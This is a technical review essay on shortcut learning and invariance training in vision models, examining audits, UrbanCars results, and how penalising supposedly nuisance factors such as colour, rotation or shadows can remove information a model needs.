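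Sarkar then sorts the problem factors into coverage gaps and shortcuts. A factor is a coverage gap if the model does badly on settings of it that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is more varied images. He calls any nuisance factor with a statistically significant *F* a shortcut, and the remedy is a set of fixed-state pairs with an invariance penalty on the network's features. A factor that fits both definitions counts as a coverage gap.

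### Shapes and small scenes

The first experiment used dSprites, a collection of simple shapes. Sarkar trained a network to name the shape from 30,000 images in which squares always stood on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right. The images included only 5 of the 40 orientations. After auditing the network on 5,000 balanced images, he continued training it with 2,000 images in varied orientations and 500 pairs of images that differed in horizontal position.

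Using this targeted data raised accuracy on balanced test images from 49.9% to 79.0% without the penalty and to 75.1% with it. The penalty may not fully explain the lower figure. According to the training formula, the penalised network used the pairs only through the penalty, without their labels, so it probably had fewer labelled images to learn from. Sarkar gives one figure per method and no spread over training runs.

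Random images from the full balanced set did better than either, with 82.4% for one sampling scheme and 85.1% for domain randomisation. Sarkar treats these as reference values that a developer could not normally reach, but the audit needed 5,000 balanced images, and a developer who can generate those can also train on them. Sarkar's project page gives much lower figures for the same two baselines, 53.8% and 53.5%, which would make targeting look far better than random sampling. He does not explain the difference.

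In the second experiment, a network labelled every pixel of small rendered scenes containing three objects. The 500 training scenes varied only in the objects' material. Lighting, background, camera angle and occlusion (how far objects cover one another) stayed fixed. Sarkar then added 100 targeted scenes and 200 pairs. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 0.948 to 0.998 with the penalty, and to 0.9995 with targeted data alone.

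The table gives each factor's *F* before and after training with the penalty. The last two columns give the share of the variance in loss that the factor accounts for, calculated as (*k* − 1)*F* ÷ [(*k* − 1)*F* + *N* − *k*], with *N* = 400 images in the audit.

| Factor | *F* before | *F* after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | 31% | 5% |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4% | 1% |
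| Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 | 3% | 1% |
| Material | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 0% |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | 5% | 33% |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | 1% | 40% |

The background effect that Sarkar calls a shortcut should probably count as a coverage gap under Sarkar's own rule. Every training scene had a plain background, so the background could not have predicted anything. It was constant during training, like the colour of the table in the robot experiments.

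### When a larger F means a smaller effect

*F* is a ratio, so its large rise for camera angle could be due to a smaller denominator. In the lighting example, suppose further training reduces the losses to 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 in dim light and 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 in bright light. The difference between the averages would fall from 2 to 0.2, but *F* would rise from 6 to 600.

Something similar may have happened in the segmentation experiment, where the network ended up with almost no mistakes. Camera angle's share of the variance rose about 37-fold, so its effect grew about sixfold (the square root of 37) relative to the overall spread of the losses. If that spread shrank by more than a factor of six, the absolute effect of camera angle got smaller. Sarkar does not report the spread, but the shortfall in overlap fell 26-fold, from 0.052 to 0.002. If the losses shrank in the same proportion,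 the differences between camera angles fell to less than a quarter of their original size, and those between light intensities to about a tenth. The average loss at each camera angle, before and after, would show whether the absolute effect of camera angle shrank.

In the shape experiment, the *F* for size rose from 5.8 to 26.3, which may even be a good sign. If a network infers shape from position, its errors don't depend on the shape's size. Once it starts to use outlines, small shapes become harder than large ones because they cover fewer pixels.

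Even if some sensitivity did grow, there is no evidence that the penalty caused it, because Sarkar repeated the audit only on the networks trained with the penalty. The networks trained on targeted data alone might show the same rise, in which case the new images or the extra training would be responsible. It is also unclear which factors the segmentation pairs varied, because the paper counts three shortcuts in the first audit, apparently including light intensity, but later describes light intensity as untargeted.

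Sarkar suggests that suppressing one factor frees capacity in the network, which then goes to other factors. That is possible, but the network had 1.9 million parameters and reached 0.9995 on these scenes, so it was hardly short of capacity. Another possibility is that information about the background or the light may have bypassed the penalised layer. The penalty applied to a single layer in the middle of the network, and the network has skip connections, which carry features from early layers directly to late ones.

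### A shortcut that averages out

The audit found orientation easily in the shape experiment (*F* = 45.9). The planted position shortcut scored only 2.1, although position predicted the shape perfectly in training. The reason is that the audit averages the loss over all shapes at each position. Take a network that uses nothing but position, and test it on balanced images:

| True shape | Left | Centre | Right |
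|---|---|---|---|
| Square | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Ellipse | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Heart | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Error rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The error rate is the same at every position and for every shape. Yet moving a square from the left to the centre changes the network's answer every time, a flip rate of 100%. The audit would give its best possible score for position to a network that relies on position completely. So the fall from 2.1 to 1.0 after training does not show that the network stopped using the shortcut.

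The effect appears in the interaction between shape and position, meaning how the loss depends on their combination. Sarkar acknowledges that his one-factor analysis can miss interactions and suggests a larger analysis for cases where they matter. Interactions matter for any shortcut of this kind, because a misleading cue does harm only when it disagrees with the state. Counting changed answers on the 500 position pairs before and after training would have been a more direct test.

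### Eight images for five factors

Sarkar also claims that a plan with only eight combinations is enough to audit five factors, each at a low and a high setting, while keeping their main effects unconfounded. Testing every combination would take 32. The shorter plan, called a fractional factorial design, varies three factors *A*, *B* and *C* freely and sets the other two by multiplication, with low as −1 and high as +1:

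*D* = *A* × *B*, *E* = *A* × *C*.

The main effects can then be separated from one another, but not from the interactions. The settings for *D* match the column for the interaction of *A* and *B*, so no analysis of these eight results can separate the two effects. Statisticians call this resolution III. Sarkar labels the plan resolution IV, which would separate main effects from two-factor interactions, but eight runs can do this for at most four factors. Sixteen runs are enough for five.

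For a position shortcut the consequences would be serious. Let *A* be the shape (square or heart), *B* the position (left or right) and *D* the orientation. The paper does not say which factor has which letter, so this assignment is only an illustration. The eight runs contain each of these rows twice:

| Shape | Position | Orientation | Answer of a network that reads position |
|---|---|---|---|
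| Square | Left | High | correct |
| Square | Right | Low | wrong |
| Heart | Left | Low | wrong |
| Heart | Right | High | correct |

The network is always correct at the high orientation and always wrong at the low one, though it ignores orientation. A tester would conclude that it cannot handle the low orientation and would generate more images at that orientation. The error did not affect Sarkar's published audits, which used the large balanced sets rather than the eight-run plan.

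### A generator that changes two things at once

Both the audit and the pairs rely on each setting changing only what its name suggests. This assumption fails in Sarkar's third experiment, where the generator's style setting also changed an object's size. The three base sizes were 8, 12 and 16 pixels. The "rough" style enlarged a medium object from 12 to 15.6 pixels, nearly the size of a large clean object, and the "sketchy" style shrank a large object from 16 to 12.6 pixels, nearly the size of a medium clean one. A pair meant to differ only in style can therefore differ by almost a whole step in size.

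The effect of applying an invariance penalty to such invalid pairs depends on the task. The pairs would do little harm to a network that names shapes, because it can safely ignore both style and size, but they would teach a network that estimates size to ignore some of the variation in size that it has to measure.

Sarkar presents the audit as a way to detect this fault without knowing about it in advance. *F* was higher for style and lower for size than with the clean generator. But it was also 4.1 lower for shape, a change almost as large as the one for style, even though both generators draw the same shapes. Differences of this size may therefore arise without any direct leak between factors, and a tester without the clean generator would have no baseline. Counting the object's pixels in both images of each pair is a more reliable check.

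### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that treating one shortcut can worsen another. They built UrbanCars, a data set of composite photographs, each showing a car in the centre, an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to its right, and a background such as an alley or a forest road. The task is to classify the car as urban (a sedan or hatchback, for instance) or country (such as a pickup truck or van). In the training images, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

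Three of the methods in the table train with labels for the background, the object or both. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of images has the highest loss. Domain-independent training learns a separate final layer for each kind of labelled cue. Subsampling discards images until all groups are equally large. The figures are percentage accuracies calculated from the averages and gaps that Li and colleagues report. "Unusual" means that the background or object does not match the car.

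| Training | Both usual | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 97.8 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Domain-independent, background labels | 96.1 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 97.5 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 96.3 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 92.4 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
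| Last Layer Ensemble | 97.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With background labels, group DRO raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by 9.5 points and lowered it on unusual objects by 17.3. With object labels, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. In both cases the model lost accuracy on one kind of image, which a rise in *F* alone does not show.

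Methods that guess the groups without labels can fail on either shortcut. EIIL, for example, infers which images go against a shortcut from the behaviour of a partly trained network. After one pass through the training data, that network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL used the network from the first pass, its accuracy was 91.3% on unusual backgrounds and 70.8% on unusual objects. When it used the network from the second pass, the figures were 74.0% and 88.7%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) also describes adding a second helper network to another method, in the hope that each helper would find a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly larger than with standard training.

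Their evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. They found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding a watermark to test images reduced one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with swapped backgrounds made the network less dependent on backgrounds, but adding the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before this training. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three pictures. Across all classes, the watermark reduced accuracy slightly less than before.

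### Lost support or greater reliance

A network's accuracy on unusual objects can fall even if it relies on the object no more than before. Suppose a network scores the right answer by adding a weight of 1 for the car and 2 each for the background and the object, subtracting a cue's weight instead when that cue is misleading. If only the object is unusual, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the answer is correct. If training then removes the background's weight, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the object, whose weight is still 2.

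To separate these possibilities, one can measure how much accuracy falls when the object becomes unusual, averaged over usual and unusual backgrounds. With standard training, accuracy falls by 12.8 points on usual backgrounds and 53.9 on unusual ones, an average of 33. With domain-independent training on background labels, the average is 28, so the object's overall effect did not increase, although accuracy on unusual objects dropped by almost 19 points. With group DRO, the average rose to 40, so the object probably did gain influence. The clearest case is subsampling with object labels, where the background's average effect rose from 37 points to 64. Subsampling also discards most of the training images, which may be part of the reason.

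Accuracy is an indirect measure here, since it cannot fall much further once a network is nearly always wrong. Fixed-state pairs would be better: a tester could change the object pasted beside a car, keep the car and background the same, and count how often the network's answer changes. Doing this before and after the background treatment would allow the two rates to be compared.

### Treating both factors together

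The ensemble in the last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. It has three final layers, one trained on the original images, one on images with swapped backgrounds and one on images with swapped objects. Another layer estimates which of these kinds an input image is and weights the three predictions accordingly. The method needs no labels for the backgrounds or objects, but the developer has to know that these are the two shortcuts.

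Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, reran the ensemble on UrbanCars with two network designs. Accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object was 47.7% with standard training, 72.1% with the ensemble and 77.3% with their own method. Their method replaces the features at a misleading cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue, at a layer chosen for each image. It needs the cue's location even when the model is in use. The main results do not separate background from object, so they cannot show whether reliance moved between the two.

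Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) did separate them in *GRIT*, using fixed-state pairs. They rebuilt UrbanCars and used CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, to turn each picture into 512 numbers. They trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, with a penalty on differences between its outputs for the two images of a pair. Each pair kept the car fixed and changed either the background or the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs and, where pairs were used, three sets of pairs.

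| Pairs | Background unusual | Object unusual | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 with changed backgrounds | 85.7 | 65.1 | 52.9 |
| 256 with changed objects | 54.7 | 80.2 | 42.6 |
| 128 of each | 76.0 | 84.4 | 68.3 |

Training with background pairs lowered accuracy on unusual objects by 11 points. Object pairs caused no such drop, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose too, so a penalty on one factor does not always reduce accuracy on another. The 11-point estimate is uncertain because the baseline's accuracy on unusual objects had a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs. With different training settings, the classifier without pairs scored 82.5% and varied much less, which makes the loss from background pairs look larger.

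Bai and colleagues' own method, GRIT, finds the main directions in which the 512 numbers differ within pairs and removes them before training the classifier, without using a penalty. With 128 pairs of each kind, it reached 71.9% on the worst combination. The researchers also trained a classifier without pairs, using the same settings as GRIT. When they chose versions of both by accuracy on the training mixture, removing the background directions lowered accuracy on unusual objects from 81.5% to 69.0%. The average effect of the object, calculated as before, rose only from 28 points to 32. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from no longer having the background as a cue, and only a little from greater reliance on the object.

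How the researchers chose the penalty's strength mattered as much as the pairs. For the results in the table, they picked the version that did best on the worst combination in a validation set where all eight combinations were equally common. When they weighted the same validation images to match the training mixture, they ended up with the weakest available penalty in 12 of 15 cases, and accuracy on the worst combination was only 30% to 33%.

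## When the ignored factor carries information

Every penalty described so far depends on a correct list of nuisance factors. If a listed factor helps to determine or reveal the right answer, training a model to ignore it reduces accuracy, and more effective training reduces it further. The flip rate does not expose this problem, because it still falls towards zero as intended.

### The error that a wrong pair forces

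Suppose an edit to the colours of a street turns a red traffic light green. The two images now have different right answers, so a model that answers both alike must be wrong about at least one of them. If this happens in a share *q* of the pairs, then *N* pairs (2*N* images) produce at least *qN* errors, and the error rate is at least

*qN* ÷ 2*N* = *q*/2.

With one such pair in ten, the model is wrong on at least 5% of the images, however good it is otherwise.

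A similar bound applies to a model whose answer can change within a pair. The model makes at least one error on a pair if its answer changes and the right answer does not, or the reverse. If the right answer changes in a fraction *q* of pairs and the model's answer changes in a fraction *r*, such mismatches make up at least |*q* − *r*| of the pairs, so the error rate is at least |*q* − *r*|/2. A perfect model therefore has a flip rate of *q* rather than zero.

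The bound counts both images of a pair equally. If one of the two appearances makes up only a tenth of the images in use, a model can be right on the common one and wrong on the rare one. Its error rate may then be as low as *q*/10, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

Colour alone is enough to identify the state of most traffic lights. A simple rule in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving data set, determines a light's state from the hue, saturation and brightness of its pixels. The rule agreed with manual labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights, and yellow caused most of the errors. A network trained to ignore hue would have to rely on which lamp in the housing is lit. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, correctly changes the label when it swaps red and green. It also turns the light upside down so that red stays at the top. The original and edited images form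 a state-change pair. If the edited image kept the old label, every such pair would be invalid (*q* = 1), and a model forced to give both images in a pair the same answer would be wrong on at least half of the images.

### Fire engines and lorries

A repainted fire engine is still a fire engine, so two images that differ only in paint have the same right answer and *q* is zero. But ignoring the paint can reduce accuracy, because paint is evidence of what the vehicle is, much as the usual background was slightly useful for recognising signs.

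Suppose a model must tell fire engines from lorries in distant or half-hidden views, and the two are equally common. Shape alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. Colour alone gives it 90% of the time, because 90% of the fire engines and 10% of the lorries are red. In some places where the model might run, the link fails: half of each class is red, and colour is right only 50% of the time. If the link holds in a share *p* of deployments, following colour has an average accuracy of

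0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*.

This exceeds 0.8 only if *p* is greater than 0.75. If the link reverses where it fails, instead of vanishing, so that colour is right 10% of the time there, *p* has to exceed 0.875. A developer who needs acceptable accuracy everywhere might choose shape even when *p* is high, since shape's accuracy never falls below 80%.

A model can also use both cues. If their errors are independent within each class, the most accurate rule is to follow colour whenever the two disagree, so shape adds no accuracy where the link holds. However, comparing the cues shows which predictions are less reliable. They agree in 74% of cases, and are then right 97% of the time. When they disagree, colour is right only 69% of the time, so a car could slow down. A model that has learned to ignore colour cannot detect this disagreement.

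Emergency vehicle markings can also help predict behaviour, since these are the vehicles that take the right of way in CARLA's stock scenarios. No published study seems to measure what a driving model loses when it learns to ignore such markings.

### A spurious feature that fills a gap in the training data

Removing a spurious feature can do harm even when the rest of the input fully determines the answer. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give a small example. The right answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ describe the state, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

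Many rules fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest squared weights. Without *s*, that rule is 2*z*₁. With *s*, it is *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. In a test case with *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 1, the right answer is 2, the rule without *s* gives 0, and the rule with *s* gives α. If α is between 0 and 4, the spurious feature *s* brings the answer closer to 2 because it carries information about *z*₂, which never varied in training. If α is negative, *s* moves the answer further from 2, so removing it helps.

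In Khani and Liang's experiments with images and online comments, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, although accuracy rose for some groups. In one case, the model also shifted to relying on another cue, as in the UrbanCars experiments. Khani and Liang then used extra unlabelled data to train models that were insensitive to the spurious feature and had about the same average accuracy as the original models.

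### Robots that lost a useful cue

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In three sets of simulated tasks, one model's success rate fell from 58–89% to zero under a coloured spotlight whose settings were found by a search. Retraining the model on images with randomly varied hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness seemed to solve the problem. In one set of tasks, the retrained model succeeded 79.4% of the time in normal light and 78.8% under the spotlight.

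But the training had taught the model to make little use of colour. With greyscale images, its success rate was still as high as 90.5%. The researchers then asked a real arm to pick up either the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls. After training with random colours, the model succeeded in at most 39 of 80 trials, about as many as if the arm had always grasped a ball but chosen which one at random. A model trained on unaltered images succeeded in 63 of 80.

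The random hues had made some training examples invalid. Turning every hue by 120° makes a red ball green and a blue ball red. The recorded movement still goes to the ball that was originally red, so the network learns to respond to "red" by reaching for the green ball instead of the red one. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only the other four properties, the arm succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

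Shadows are harder to classify as nuisance or information. If light falls at 45°, a cube held 3 cm above a table casts its shadow 3 cm to one side of where it would fall if the cube were resting there. For a robot with a single camera, that gap may be the clearest sign of the cube's height. But moving the lamp moves the shadow too, so a developer could easily list shadows as a nuisance. D'urso and colleagues warn that training features to ignore such cues may remove information needed for control, but they did not test this. After training with moved lamps, their best cube-transfer robot succeeded in every lighting condition, so either that task does not need shadows or the network learned to allow for the lamp's position.

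### Features trained before anyone knows the task

The list of nuisance factors is most likely to be wrong when a developer writes it before choosing the task. Developers normally do this in contrastive learning, a way of training on unlabelled photographs. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different crops and colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features, which works like an invariance penalty on the features, and to give other photographs different ones.

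Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tested what a network loses when it is trained to ignore rotation. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features to tell which of four orientations an image was in. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time with standard contrastive training, but only 43.3% when the altered copies included rotated ones. Accuracy at naming objects also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

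To fix this, they give the network several final branches. One branch learns to ignore every alteration, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one, so the layers the branches share have to keep the information. Trained with rotated copies, this design reached 65.2% accuracy on the rotation task.

Their evidence about colour is less direct. Adding the colour-sensitive branch's features to those of the fully invariant branch raised accuracy on a 1,010-species dataset from 38.5% to 42.9%. On flowers, with ten labelled images per class, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.5%. But the branches sensitive to rotation and texture gave similar gains, so part of the benefit may come from having more features.

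*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) tested this more specifically by varying the strength of the colour changes. Stronger changes left less colour information in the features, and accuracy on flowers and food fell as that information was lost. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), colour changes may help with most ImageNet categories but harm flowers, while rotation has the opposite effect. A single list of augmentations may therefore not suit every class, even within one dataset.

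### Different content, same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the general fault, in which the right answer changes but the network's output does not. They call this excessive invariance. To find examples, they built classifiers that lose no information until the last step. Such a network converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and can run backwards to recover the image. The first few numbers, one per class, are the class scores *z*ₛ, and the classifier ignores the rest, *z*ₙ.

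The researchers took the scores from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, and ran the network backwards:

*x*\* = *F*⁻¹(*z*ₛ from A, *z*ₙ from B).

The resulting picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adjusting the pixels of one image until its scores matched those of another produced nearly the same result with an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

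Any network that reduces an image to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores. The important finding is that the matching images looked fairly natural and clearly showed something else. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary training loss, which rewards the right answer but not the use of all the evidence for it. On handwritten digits, a second classifier given only the ignored numbers had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the network's own scores.

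They therefore changed the loss to

*L* = (main classifier's loss) − (second classifier's loss).

The second classifier predicts the digit from the ignored numbers, and the network is trained to make it fail. Another training term encourages the scores and the ignored numbers to be independent. The second classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, while the main classifier's stayed almost the same, at 0.38%. Swapping the ignored numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The separation was incomplete, since a classifier with no information would be wrong about 90% of the time.

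The new loss also reduced errors caused by planted shortcuts. In one test, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image identified the digit during training, but the pixel was absent during testing. The same network design had an error rate of 57.1% with the ordinary loss and 34.7% with the new one. When the cue was a background texture, the rates were 73.7% and 60.0%. The network that relied on the shortcut was excessively invariant to the digit's shape because the cue alone was enough to fit the training data.

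### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against oversensitivity to harmless changes can make a classifier more likely to ignore changes that matter. A common defence trains the classifier to keep its answer when each pixel changes by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is smaller than the smallest change that alters the right answer, the classifier may still react to harmless changes larger than ε, but if ε is bigger, it has to ignore some changes that matter.

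To test this, the researchers altered handwritten digits within such limits, both by hand and with a program, and asked 40 people to label the results. The program moved each digit towards the most similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. With ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the people who judged an image agreed on a new digit for 88% of the images altered by hand and 37% of those altered by the program.

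One of the classifiers they tested had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test digits, it would keep the correct original label under any change up to 0.4. On the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the right answer. Networks without any defence did better. Among the program's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels on 51%, compared with 8% for a robust classifier called Binary-ABS.

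A simulator avoids part of this problem because it defines a pair by what changed in the scene rather than by how much the pixels changed. It can darken the whole sky without changing the correct steering angle, or turn a traffic light green by changing only a few pixels. Someone still has to decide which changes should affect the answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

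### Over-invariance

Removing a spurious cue can also make a network drop part of the state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Let *Z* be the features that predict the answer *Y* as well as all available features together, both in training and in use. A subset *O* of them is over-invariant if

E_train[*Y* | *O*] = E_train[*Y* | *Z*] but E_test[*Y* | *O*] ≠ E_test[*Y* | *Z*].

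*O* is sufficient during training but not afterwards. If both brake lamps are visible on every training car, a network that uses only the left lamp does as well in training as one that uses both, but it does worse on cars whose left lamp is hidden.

DivIL adds a contrastive loss to an existing invariance loss:

*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_inv + β*L*_con.

The network must then tell individual images apart, which requires more detail than predicting their labels. For images, the program makes the altered copies by blanking out random pixels. To encourage more varied features, it also sets part of the feature list to zero before computing the contrastive loss.

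The table gives accuracy on coloured digits, averaged over five runs. VREx and Fishr are methods of the same kind as invariant risk minimisation.

| Training | Misleading colours | Grey digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.18% | 70.74% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65.30% | 66.66% |
| The same with DivIL | 66.40% | 66.97% |
| VREx | 67.05% | 68.96% |
| The same with DivIL | 67.50% | 69.30% |
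| Fishr | 69.18% | 70.35% |
| The same with DivIL | 69.25% | 70.43% |

Grey digits have no colour cue, so accuracy on them shows how well a network uses shape. Invariant risk minimisation scored four points lower on them than ordinary training, which is consistent with over-invariance, while Fishr scored almost the same as ordinary training. DivIL recovered little of the loss. Its gains with misleading colours were 1.10, 0.45 and 0.07 points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.8 to 1.5 points. For images, the evidence that over-invariance occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence that DivIL corrects it. Some gains outside vision were larger. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DivIL scored 59.2% on one set of unfamiliar text, compared with 55.5% for invariant risk minimisation.

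Invariant risk minimisation needs no list of nuisance factors. As *Against All Likelihood* (2026) restates it, the method seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every training set. It would therefore keep paint as a cue for fire engines if the link were equally strong in all of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in their linear model, the number of training sets must exceed the number of independent nuisance dimensions. Otherwise, the method's optimal solution relies on nuisance features, even with unlimited data. For non-linear networks, they constructed a classifier that almost satisfies the method's penalty and follows the right rule on nearly all the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on sufficiently different data. Their proof does not establish that training would find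 such a classifier.

### Ways to keep the information

Penalising outputs instead of features protects other tasks that use the same network, such as recognising fire engines by their paint. The closest test of this idea is the branched network of Xiao and colleagues, which kept the information about rotation. The study of sound and video compared penalties at different depths, but it measured error only on the penalised task. Penalising outputs does not help when the penalised task itself needs the factor.

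A developer can also leave informative factors off the list of what varies within a pair. The robot arm trained with fixed hue is the clearest success. Tramèr and colleagues similarly added small rotations and shifts, which do not change a digit, to their robustness training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but when the training also covered large pixel changes, they still agreed less often than an undefended network. Both methods apply the same list to every image. With a simulator, a developer could vary the list by state, for instance by penalising sensitivity to paint only when a vehicle is close and fully visible. D'urso and colleagues restricted their edits by hand but did not compare them with unrestricted ones.

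State-change pairs with correct labels work in the opposite direction. A model that gives both images in such a pair the same answer is wrong on at least one, so the ordinary training loss already penalises it. These pairs protect only the information that changes within them, so swapping red and green lamps does not help preserve information about shadows. None of the experiments above tests whether adding state-change pairs to an invariance penalty prevents the loss of information. BEVLight's additional task of predicting queues and vehicle counts has a similar purpose, and it shortened waits.

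Another option is to leave the model unchanged and average its predictions over the nuisance values. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, define the averaged prediction as

*p̄* = Σₐ *w*(*a*) × *g*(*x*ₐ),

where *x*ₐ is the image remade with nuisance value *a*, *g* is the model's predicted probability and the weights *w* add up to 1. They tested this on classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. A generative model remade each X-ray for two sexes and eight ages, giving 16 versions.

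The method is proposed for evaluating classifiers, not for training them. In a test, classifiers were made increasingly biased in nine steps. The loss of the averaged prediction rose in 8.33 of these steps on average over three repetitions, and the ordinary loss rose in 6.33. Averaging did not improve the predictions themselves, and for the classifier with no added bias it raised the loss from 0.444 to 0.501. Disease was equally common in both sexes and in three age groups of the test set, so losing clues from age and sex is unlikely to explain much of this increase. Imperfect generated images are a more likely cause.

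Averaging would not help with the fire engines when colour is informative. If the model judges every vehicle in the same set of colours with the same weights, the result cannot depend on the vehicle's real colour, and a model that uses colour alone drops to 50%. The network still has the colour information, so an operator could average where the colour link is doubtful and use the plain prediction where it holds, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

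Developers can check part of the list before training by asking people to label the two images of each pair separately. If the labels differ in 6 of 200 pairs, *q* is about 3%, and a model forced to give both images in a pair the same answer will be wrong on at least about 1.5% of the images. This check cannot reveal the fire-engine problem, because a repainted fire engine keeps its label. To test for that problem, a developer could train one model on the usual colours and another on random ones, then compare them on distant and half-hidden vehicles in the places where the model will run.
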